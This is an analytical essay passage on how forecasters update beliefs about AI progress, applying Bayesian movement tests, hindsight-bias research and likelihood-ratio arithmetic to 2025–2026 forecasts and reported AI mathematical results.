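Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know how strong the evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proposed a test that doesn't require this. It builds on the theorem that if a Bayesian starts with probability p, the squared changes in their probability add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time they learn the answer. Augenblick and Rabin call this sum "movement" and call p(1 − p), calculated from the current probability, "uncertainty". Over any period, a Bayesian's expected movement should equal the expected fall in their uncertainty, so researchers can use the test before anyone knows the answer.

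In their example, a person watches two fair coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The initial probability is 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, as the theorem requires.

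Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved unusually far on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on Betfair, a large sports betting market, nearly passed the test.

These forecasters overreacted, while Edwards's students underreacted. The two findings are compatible if most daily political news is weak evidence. Most AI news may be weak evidence too.

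The test needs many forecasts to work well. A single forecast that starts at 50% would be suspicious only if its total movement exceeded 2.69, which is equivalent to more than 10 swings between 0% and 50%. No single forecast can fail by moving too little. Testing forecasts of a quantity, such as a date or a score, also requires knowing how widely the forecaster spread their probability. A one-year change in an expected date is large for someone who was sure of the date to within a few months, but small for someone who was unsure by decades.

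### LEAP's revised view of 2040

The expert panel LEAP answered the same long-range question twice, in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

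| Group | Mean level in 2025 | Mean level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down.

The experts' increase of 0.20 levels over nine months of rapid progress looks reasonable given how widely their probabilities were spread. In 2026 the average expert gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If the remaining 30% was mostly on level 7, with some on level 6, the variance was about 1.3. Nine months is about a twentieth of the time from mid-2025 to the end of 2040. If information about AI's impact arrives at an even pace, the expected squared change in nine months is about 0.06, or a typical change of a quarter of a level. The experts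 moved slightly less than that and the superforecasters somewhat more.

The individual forecasts moved much further. Since 26% of participants changed by more than one level, the average squared change was above 0.26, at least four times the limit from this calculation. Changes this large would make sense only if the nine months had settled a fifth of the uncertainty about 2040, and in that case most people should have moved in the same direction. Instead, 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by that much. Many probably forgot their earlier answer and came up with a new one. Their random changes largely cancelled out, which is why the average moved so much less.

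None of this shows whether the average should have risen by 0.20. Suppose an expert gave levels 8 and 9 a 50% chance each. Raising their mean by 0.20 means raising level 9 to 70%, which is right only if they thought the progress they saw was 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for level 9 as in one heading for level 8. LEAP's published averages don't show whether experts thought this.

### Which trend to extend

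Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier AGI forecast also turned out to be too slow, made a more precise revision in 2026 to her forecast of the time horizons that METR measures on software tasks, and explained it in detail. In January, she had forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5.

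Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that she now expected more than 100 hours. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the benchmark's 19 longest tasks at least once. But there were so few long tasks that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cotra's footnotes give the calculations she could have made in January. Each starts from a five-hour horizon and extends a different trend to the end of the year.

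| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, and raised the result slightly in case the recent trend was faster. She said she took the faster trend seriously, so even by her own reasoning her median and 80th percentile should have been higher. She also thought she should have used only the previous year's data.

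If the trend instead starts from 12 hours in early February, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives about 100 hours by the end of the year, close to her new forecast. The old seven-month doubling time would have given only 35. Switching to the faster trend, which she could have done in January, would have raised her forecast from 24 to 54 hours. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of her revision, and the rest came from the new measurement.

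The measurement alone did not justify the switch. The horizon in February should have been about 7 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 9 with a 3.5-month doubling time. Judging by the lower end of METR's interval, an estimate of 12 hours was less than twice as likely on the faster trend, so it provided slightly less than one bit of evidence. But Cotra had other evidence too, including agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Her revision looks more like a late correction of a forecast that was too low when she made it than an overreaction to one noisy result.

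She didn't raise all her forecasts. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, but by March she thought 10% was about right again.

Six weeks after Cotra's revision, LEAP's panel still forecast as if the slower trend would continue. On 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Reaching 3.4 hours by then would mean doubling about every seven months, the same rate as the long-run trend in Cotra's table. Growth at the 2025 rate would lead to nearly 8 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

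The experts' longer forecast implied even slower progress, with a median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every seven months, it passes eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but their forecast suggests that they gave recent measurements little weight. The superforecasters said 2028, which fits their forecast for 2026 better. LEAP had not asked the panel again after the Mythos result, so these numbers show that the forecasts were too low but not how much the panel changed them after learning of the result.

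### The swing in AGI timelines

During 2025, many people who follow AI pushed back their AGI forecasts, then revised them again early in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later.

People had been very excited at the start of 2025 about the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers hoped that training models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, would also make them better at tasks such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also concluded that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models more time to think, which was expensive and would be hard to repeat on the same scale.

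In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released much better programming models on the same day, and programmers reported that AI was transforming their work. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged a weakness in the argument about cost. The price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a method that is too expensive at first may soon be affordable.

80,000 Hours thinks the change of mood in 2025 probably went too far and the reversal in 2026 was probably going too far as well. That may be true of the mood, but the Metaculus forecast changed less than its 28-month shift suggests. If its forecasters thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each month, a year without AGI or other relevant news should make their median date a year later. That accounts for 12 of the 28 months. The other 16 correspond to a fall in the yearly chance of AGI from about 10% to 8.5%.

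On the same assumption, the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 fell from 47% to 36%. The passing of time explains the fall to 41%. The remaining five points require a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, or a third of a bit of evidence, which a disappointing year for the main new training method could easily provide.

A Bayesian also moves back when the news changes, so the reversal in 2026 doesn't prove that the earlier change was a mistake. The reversal would be evidence of overreaction if people could have predicted it in late 2025, or if the forecast had swung back and forth many times. One fall of 11 points adds only about 0.013 to total movement, so a single forecast would need around 200 such changes before the test could reject it as Bayesian.

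### The market on P versus NP

A much larger move followed the mathematical results of November 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noted that the price on the prediction market Kalshi for P versus NP being settled before 2028 had gone from 5% to over 50% in about a week. That is a likelihood ratio of at least 19, or 4.2 bits.

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that there is no fast way to calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, using only additions and multiplications. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, which has almost the same formula but with some minus signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

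The next day, OpenAI released a proof that the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4, and that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised by the proof that no method can do better. A proof of P ≠ NP must also show that no fast method exists for certain problems, and he had never expected a result like OpenAI's to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He now felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

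The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow disagreed. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he called the result a major step but argued that it provides no technique for ordinary computation. The proof covers only methods that add and multiply, which may be far weaker than what a computer can do. For example, a fast randomised method can check whether an algebraic calculation always gives zero, but the corresponding question for even very simple logic circuits is as hard as any problem in NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he wrote that he still expected no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He likened using language models on the problem to asking many cavemen to get to the moon.

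A reader named Patrick replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months or days, so being confident that AI will fail is like being confident that people would fail for centuries. People eventually proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, although the proof required ruling out every possible arrangement. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch gives another reason for caution in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). He recalls that in January he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another central problem in the field, to take 10–20 years, but an AI proved it within the year.

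Patrick's argument is a good reply to a flat "never in my lifetime", but it doesn't support a 50% chance by the end of 2027. For that, AI would have to do those centuries of work very soon, and the work would have to be enough.

Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but thought the original 5% had been too low. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose traders give P versus NP a 60% chance of being settled before 2028 if AI can now handle the deepest problems of this kind, and 1% if it can't. A price of 5% then implies a 7% chance that AI can, and a price of 50% implies 83%. To justify that move, the week's results would have to be 67 times as likely if AI has this ability as if it doesn't. Three independent results with a likelihood ratio of four each would almost be enough. But these results came from similar AI systems within days of each other, so their combined ratio was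 probably much lower. If the price had started at 15%, a ratio of 16 would have been enough to reach 50%. The traders may therefore have moved too far for one week's news and still ended near a sensible price, because they had given too little weight to October's results.

The best evidence of overreaction comes from comparing the market's prices for different dates, because it doesn't depend on how strongly the November proofs bear on P versus NP. According to Mowshowitz, the market gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution in the 37 days left in 2026. If the chance before 2028 was 50%, an average 37-day period in 2027 had only about a 5% chance, given no earlier resolution. A chance three times as high in the rest of 2026 would make sense only if traders had a special reason to expect a proof then, such as a rumour that a company already had one. Mowshowitz thought that 16% was too high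 and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

Fortnow, by contrast, says that his beliefs have "not wavered even in this AI age". If he was surprised that AI proved VP ≠ VNP in 2026, and saw that result as a major step towards results like P ≠ NP, he should have become at least slightly more confident of seeing P ≠ NP proved. He may have done so, since someone who went from 1% to 5% would still say that they don't expect a proof in their lifetime, despite updating by more than two bits.

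## Explaining the result afterwards

Fortnow reported that his beliefs about P versus NP had not wavered. Any such report deserves some doubt, because learning an outcome changes people's memory of what they expected, and they tend to judge the outcome more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

### Remembered forecasts

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and could have ended in four ways. One group read only the passage. Fischhoff told four other groups that one of the endings had occurred, a different one for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

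| Ending | Readers who were told no ending | Readers told that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The British won, but people who were told a false ending also thought that ending more likely. Hearing an ending raised the odds people gave it by 1 to 1.4 bits, at least as much evidence as the Olympiad gold medal provided about Christiano and Yudkowsky. The passage itself contained nothing to justify that increase. Readers also changed their minds about which facts in the passage mattered, so that the ending they had heard seemed to follow from them.

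In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or as other students who didn't know it would. They still overestimated its probability. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the first of these experiments with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment.

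Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied real forecasts in *"I knew it would happen"* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the same students to recall their answers as exactly as possible. The students generally remembered their probabilities as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not. About two thirds showed this bias after two weeks, and more than four fifths after three to six months.

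A small error of this kind can remove most of an update. Suppose that at the start of 2026, an observer thought there was a 20% chance that AI progress in mathematics was fast rather than slow. They gave AI a 20% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis that year if progress was fast and a 1% chance if it was slow, or about 5% overall. If AI then proved it, they should be 83% sure that progress is fast. But if they now felt that the proof had a 10% chance even under slow progress, they would say they had given it 12% overall, which would still sound as if they were surprised, and they would be only 33% sure that progress is fast.

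Other people update their beliefs about AI correctly, but then misremember having held their new view all along. Because they forget that they were wrong, they don't reassess their own judgement and will trust their next forecast too much.

### Defending a failed forecast

Even people who remember their forecasts correctly can explain away the ones that failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 political experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For some questions, he also asked them beforehand how likely each outcome was under their own view and under a rival view, so he could calculate how much they should update. Experts whose forecasts failed updated much less than their own answers required, and those who explained most events with one big idea updated least. People have defended forecasts about AI in much the same ways as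 these experts defended theirs.

Some experts said they were right but early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The State of AI Report gave a similar account of its misses. This is a fair defence if the forecaster becomes less confident about the speed of change and names a new deadline, because a forecast without a deadline can't be proved wrong.

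Other forecasters said their failed predictions were almost right. Experts who had expected Canada to break up could point out that Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by about one percentage point. Someone who had bet on a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis could point to Alessandro Masullo, who has written a 940-page draft without AI. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. If it holds up, it will show that people were closer to a proof than most forecasters thought, but it will hardly change what we can learn about AI from Claude's proof.

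A third group attributed the result to a freak event. After the Riemann proof, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy came close to saying this when he said that Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". If the proof depended on a rare combination of mathematician and machine, nobody should expect another soon. The other major proofs of that autumn make this explanation less plausible. The suggestion that the problem was easier than expected also limits the lesson to one case.

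Some experts who had overestimated the Soviet threat said they had made the right mistake, because underestimating it would have been worse. People who warn of an AI catastrophe that doesn't come could say the same. They might be right that caution was sensible, but they would still have to lower their probability of catastrophe. A homeowner can be glad to have bought fire insurance and still conclude, after 30 years without a fire, that the risk was small.

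Each of these defences is sometimes right, and Tetlock took them seriously. He was suspicious because experts used them mainly when their forecasts failed. Experts whose forecasts came true rarely volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. An expert who claims partial credit for a near miss should also give up some credit for a forecast that only narrowly came true.

### Intelligence as whatever machines can't do

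When a machine succeeds at a task, people can also keep their view of machines by deciding that the task isn't a sign of intelligence. This tendency is called the "AI effect". Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, describes a chorus of critics who responded to each new success by saying that it wasn't thinking.

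Measured evidence is scarce and somewhat indirect. In *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023), people who had read about advances in AI rated attributes that machines seem to lack, such as humour, morality and love, as more essential to being human than people who had not read about AI did. So news about AI can change what people value in themselves, but the experiments did not test whether people stop calling a task "intelligent" after a machine does it.

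It is sometimes correct to withdraw the claim that a task requires intelligence. In 1979 Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His conclusion was fair, because Deep Blue clearly could do nothing but play chess.

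But someone who reaches this conclusion has also learned that they are bad at telling which tasks require general intelligence, and should be less sure about the next one. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80% chance that they are a good judge, meaning that 90% of the tasks they name really do require it, and a 20% chance that they are a poor judge, meaning that only 30% do. They should be 78% confident about the first task they name. If a narrow machine does that task, they should be 52% confident about their second choice, and if a narrow machine does that one too, 35% confident about their third. His 2023 interview suggests that Hofstadter eventually learned this lesson. People who show the AI effect keep naming new tasks with the same confidence.

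*On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026), written a week after the Riemann proof, describes a fellow researcher who had just told Häggström that no AI has independently posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis because AI is incapable of genuine creativity. Häggström considered this frantic goalpost-moving. Posing good questions may well be a different skill from answering them. But the Riemann hypothesis became famous partly because of what happened in the 167 years after Riemann posed it, so if an AI posed an equally good question tomorrow, nobody could recognise how good it was for a long time.

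### Mathematics as understanding

Many mathematicians responded to the 2026 results by saying the machines had missed the point of mathematics. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

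The medallists did not deny that AI could solve important open problems, but they argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Goedecke, *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, 2026). Companies that use famous problems to show off their models could therefore damage the field even while solving its problems. They also complained about hurried announcements and poor attribution. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports that the medallists were worried about students too, who learn to do research by working on problems themselves (*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, 2026).

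Terence Tao was among the signatories, though he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Tao wrote that the situation had become much worse and that companies were racing to build powerful systems regardless of their value to society. He had changed his mind about the companies' conduct, which is a separate matter from how capable their systems are.

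After the Riemann proof, two philosophers of mathematics, De Toffoli and Duede, went further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think that a proof justifies belief because people can understand it and share its ideas, and that the AI's formal proof allows neither. They start from the fact that a reader can in principle check a proof without taking anyone's word for it. Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and the usual explanation of why they are still convincing is that mathematicians could convert them into complete formal proofs. De Toffoli and Duede reject the conclusion that formal proofs are therefore the ideal.

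De Toffoli and Duede's argument is stronger about understanding than about belief. As sunshowers (2026) points out in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, a system like Lean is meant to separate the two. If the logical system is sound and the software implements it correctly, a reader can know that a theorem is true without following its proof. This requires trusting software, but De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already rely on colleagues' work outside their own specialties. Several independent checking programs are also probably more reliable than a few tired referees.

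sunshowers was replying to the astrophysicist and science communicator Angela Collier, who had joked that she too had proved the hypothesis, in 250,000 pages that nobody could check. People could check it, and had. The page count was also wrong. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke and that the real length is about 60,000. That is still far too long for anyone to read, so the complaint about understanding stands.

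This complaint predates the recent AI results, so it would be unfair to call it an excuse invented for them. In 1976, two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking far more cases than a person could. The Fields medallist William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the resulting controversy arose mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was. He thought the right question about mathematicians was how they advance human understanding, and Collas (2026) starts from the same question in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

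Mathematicians had not always acted on this view. In April, months before the largest AI results, Bessis wrote in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that the hard part of his own best work had been finding the right definitions, and that the theorems were easy after that. But he became known for solving a classical problem, because his profession gave the best jobs to people who proved the hardest theorems and looked down on those who explained them. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, made a related criticism of the declaration in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He wrote that mathematicians had spent decades rewarding output, and that it would be strange to blame machines for producing it efficiently.

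Doğan also asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at the rest of mathematics. Goedecke shares this doubt and thinks the complaint depends on AI solving problems "the hard way", without useful new ideas. He thinks it is too early to know whether this is true. He adds that a proof nobody understands can still help people find one they can understand, since they no longer have to worry that the statement is false.

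Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of proof have always changed. The human proof classifying finite simple groups ran to thousands of pages, more than any individual could fully absorb. He wrote that if celebrated problems turn out not to be very difficult for machines, that is itself a discovery. He is right, though as an employee of an AI company he has an obvious interest in mathematicians seeing it that way.

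The value of the Riemann proof is a separate question from how far the proof should change forecasts about AI. For someone who had given AI a 1% chance of producing a valid proof in 2026, the result carried 6.6 bits of surprise, whether the proof is beautiful or unreadable. The objection about understanding reduces the update only for someone who had forecast that AI would advance human understanding, and it is too early to score that forecast.

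### Marcus before and after the proof

In September 2024, Gary Marcus criticised an OpenAI employee for suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Two days after the proof, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to draw large conclusions from it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have found the proof alone. Claude also relied on Lean and its huge library of formal mathematics, and no comparable resources exist for medicine or business. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, an amazing result that did not lead to much else.

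The point about Lean was not new. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields. In September of that year, writing about OpenAI's o1 model, he suggested that training data might be easier to generate for some parts of mathematics than for other subjects. This gives him a better record than people who simply said AI couldn't reason, but it makes his criticism of the OpenAI employee harder to defend. If these methods would work best in mathematics, a famous mathematical problem was a reasonable target. His November post does not return to that criticism.

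Before the proof, Marcus (2026) had also raised reasonable concerns about OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, he complained that the company had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure or failure rate, and concluded that the system might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean with no wider value.

The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of Marcus's case. IBM built Deep Blue for chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions in ordinary language. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, but Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes one. A known argument proves a version of the hypothesis for a simpler kind of number system, using an idea that is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude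 looked for a substitute in long chains of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one mathematical setting to another, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Number theorists will need time to judge how original this is, but Marcus was too quick to suggest that the proof contained nothing new.

### People who say they saw it coming

Optimists about AI have hindsight bias too, and theirs is more likely to show after a success. A reader calling themselves Fan of the Blog commented under *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), posted on the day of the announcement, that the result had been "very predictable", and cited a bet they had made on the site. The reader deserves credit for betting beforehand. But "very predictable" would be justified only if they had put the chance at 95% rather than 30%, and a one-penny stake is little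 evidence of which they believed.

Claude's result about the zeros in August 2026 and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October now look like steps toward the proof. But in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. People who know the outcome find different facts important, as Fischhoff's readers did.

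The same bias can make earlier doubters look more foolish than they were. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof came 16 months later, which makes his answer look like a terrible forecast, but he had denied only that a proof was clearly coming. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, and said some or all of them might be solved soon.

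Aaronson had an unusually good opportunity to check himself, because at a dinner the night before the announcement someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because the quasi-Riemann result had come so close. He gave no probability, so his answer can't be scored, but he did not claim afterwards to have expected the proof to arrive the next morning.

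At a recorded seminar in September 2025, someone asked Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he predicted AI. He calls this "not such a bad prediction", which seems about right. He predicted who would solve the problem but not when, and he admits that the announcement came as a huge surprise.

In 2024, Andrew Sutherland said that if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Snider (2026) points out in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that Yudkowsky named the same problem that year as a threshold for dangerous AI. Neither was predicting when a proof would come, so neither gets credit for timing, but both had treated an AI proof as alarming before there was one.

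Yudkowsky later made a stronger claim, that people had named this one result as the obvious warning sign for three decades. There is less evidence for this. Williams mentions an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a machine asked to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom used the example to show the danger of giving a powerful machine a careless goal, and did not treat a proof as a sign that such a machine had arrived.

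### Telling an excuse from a revision

People should sometimes change their standards after a result, for example when they learn that a test was flawed or that a task was less closely connected to other abilities than they thought. Three questions help separate these cases from excuses. Did anyone state the standard before the result? Would the opposite result have counted against the view? Does the new explanation predict anything that the old view did not?

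The question about timing matters because someone who has already seen a success and can choose among ten reasons to discount it will nearly always find one that fits. The question about the opposite result applies conservation of expected evidence again. If an unreadable proof counts against AI, a short and illuminating one would have had to count in its favour.

| Explanation | Stated beforehand? | Would the opposite have counted? | What it predicts |
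|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics aims at understanding | Yes, by Thurston in 1994 | Yes, an illuminating proof would have met the standard | Mathematicians will gain little until someone explains the proof |
| AI does best where it can check answers | Yes, by Marcus in 2024 | Yes, if other fields had advanced just as fast | Slower progress where answers are hard to check |
| AI can't pose a question as good as Riemann's | Not as a condition, as far as Häggström tells it | Only if someone can recognise such a question | Nothing testable yet |
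| The proof is a warning sign | Yes, by Yudkowsky and Sutherland in 2024 | Slightly, for each year without a proof | AI will soon speed up AI research |

Whether an explanation can be tested is a separate question from whether it is true. Marcus's view that AI does best where it can check answers is a serious one because evidence could disprove it. He will have to give it up if AI makes equally fast progress in medicine or business over the next two years.

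Timothy Gowers offers a good example of a standard set in advance. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that on 12 August 2026 he distinguished refuting a general claim from proving one. A machine can refute a claim by guessing until it finds one object that breaks the rule, but to prove a claim it needs an argument that covers every case. The distinction could have become an excuse if Gowers had added another when the proofs arrived. Instead, according to Snider, he was among those who treated the Riemann proof as a bad sign for AI safety.

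Snider disagrees with them. He accepts that the proof means powerful AI is coming soon, but thinks people should not raise their probability of catastrophe, because AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world. He considers that order lucky for safety. His argument would be more persuasive if he or others had said before the proof that the reverse order would be worse, and how much worse. But it does imply that he should become more worried if AI systems soon become able to act widely in the world without human help, because the gap between the two abilities will have been short.

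### Brooks's scorecard

The surest protection against both hindsight and excuses is to publish dated forecasts and grade them in public. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, has done this since 1 January 2018, when he posted a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, but for many he predicted only that they would happen no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime.

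One of Brooks's predictions was that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In his January 2024 review, he counted this as correct and named large language models as the big thing. He admitted that a year earlier he had thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. He deserves credit for the date and the admission, but the grade is generous because large language models are a form of deep learning. A strict grader would have left the question open until 2027.

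The "no earlier than" predictions raise a different difficulty, because they are correct whenever the event hasn't happened by the date given. Suppose Brooks gives an event a 2% chance of happening before his date and a more optimistic rival gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen by then, Brooks gains about an eighth of a bit on the rival. If it does, he loses 2.3 bits. One early arrival therefore cancels the gains from about 19 correct predictions, so a long run of them can be less impressive than it looks. Brooks could fix this by giving a probability with each date. Even without probabilities, his original wording appears beside each grade, so readers who think he has graded himself too generously can regrade the predictions.

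## How far an update should travel

A scorecard like Brooks's grades each prediction separately, but people usually care about a pass because of what might follow from it. A high test score may indicate a general ability, that ability may lead AI to transform the economy sooner, and an earlier transformation may make a catastrophe more likely. The pass is weaker evidence for each step than for the one before it.

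### From a pass to a catastrophe

Suppose a pass raises an observer's probability that AI has some general ability from 30% to 70%. The observer thinks a later outcome, such as AI automating most scientific research by 2035, has a 40% chance if AI has the ability and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Before the pass, the probability of the outcome was:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%

After the pass, it is:

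0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%

The ability became 40 points more likely, but the outcome only 8 points, because the ability makes a difference of only 20 points to the outcome's chances. In general:

change in P(outcome) = change in P(ability) × [P(outcome | ability) − P(outcome | no ability)]

If a catastrophe has a 15% chance with the outcome and 5% without it, the same rule turns the 8 points into 0.8.

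| Claim | Before the pass | After the pass | Likelihood ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has the general ability | 30% | 70% | 5.4 | 2.4 bits |
| The later outcome happens | 26% | 34% | 1.5 | 0.6 bits |
| A catastrophe happens | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.1 | 0.2 bits |

The likelihood ratio can't grow along the chain from passing the task to having the ability to the outcome. Someone who knew only whether the outcome would happen would still have to guess whether AI has the ability, so they would estimate the chance of a pass as a weighted average of the chances with and without it. The weights depend on whether the outcome happens, but the two resulting averages can't be further apart than the two chances they are made from.

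This assumes that the pass matters to the outcome only as evidence of the ability. A famous proof may also attract investment or lead governments to regulate AI, and an observer has to count those effects separately. The final change can also be large. If the outcome were impossible without the ability, its probability would have risen from 12% to 28%.

### From VP ≠ VNP to P ≠ NP

Experts can disagree about how much a result implies even for a closely related problem. After AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far", while Fortnow still did not expect one in his lifetime.

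Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about when somebody will find a proof. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. That increase requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

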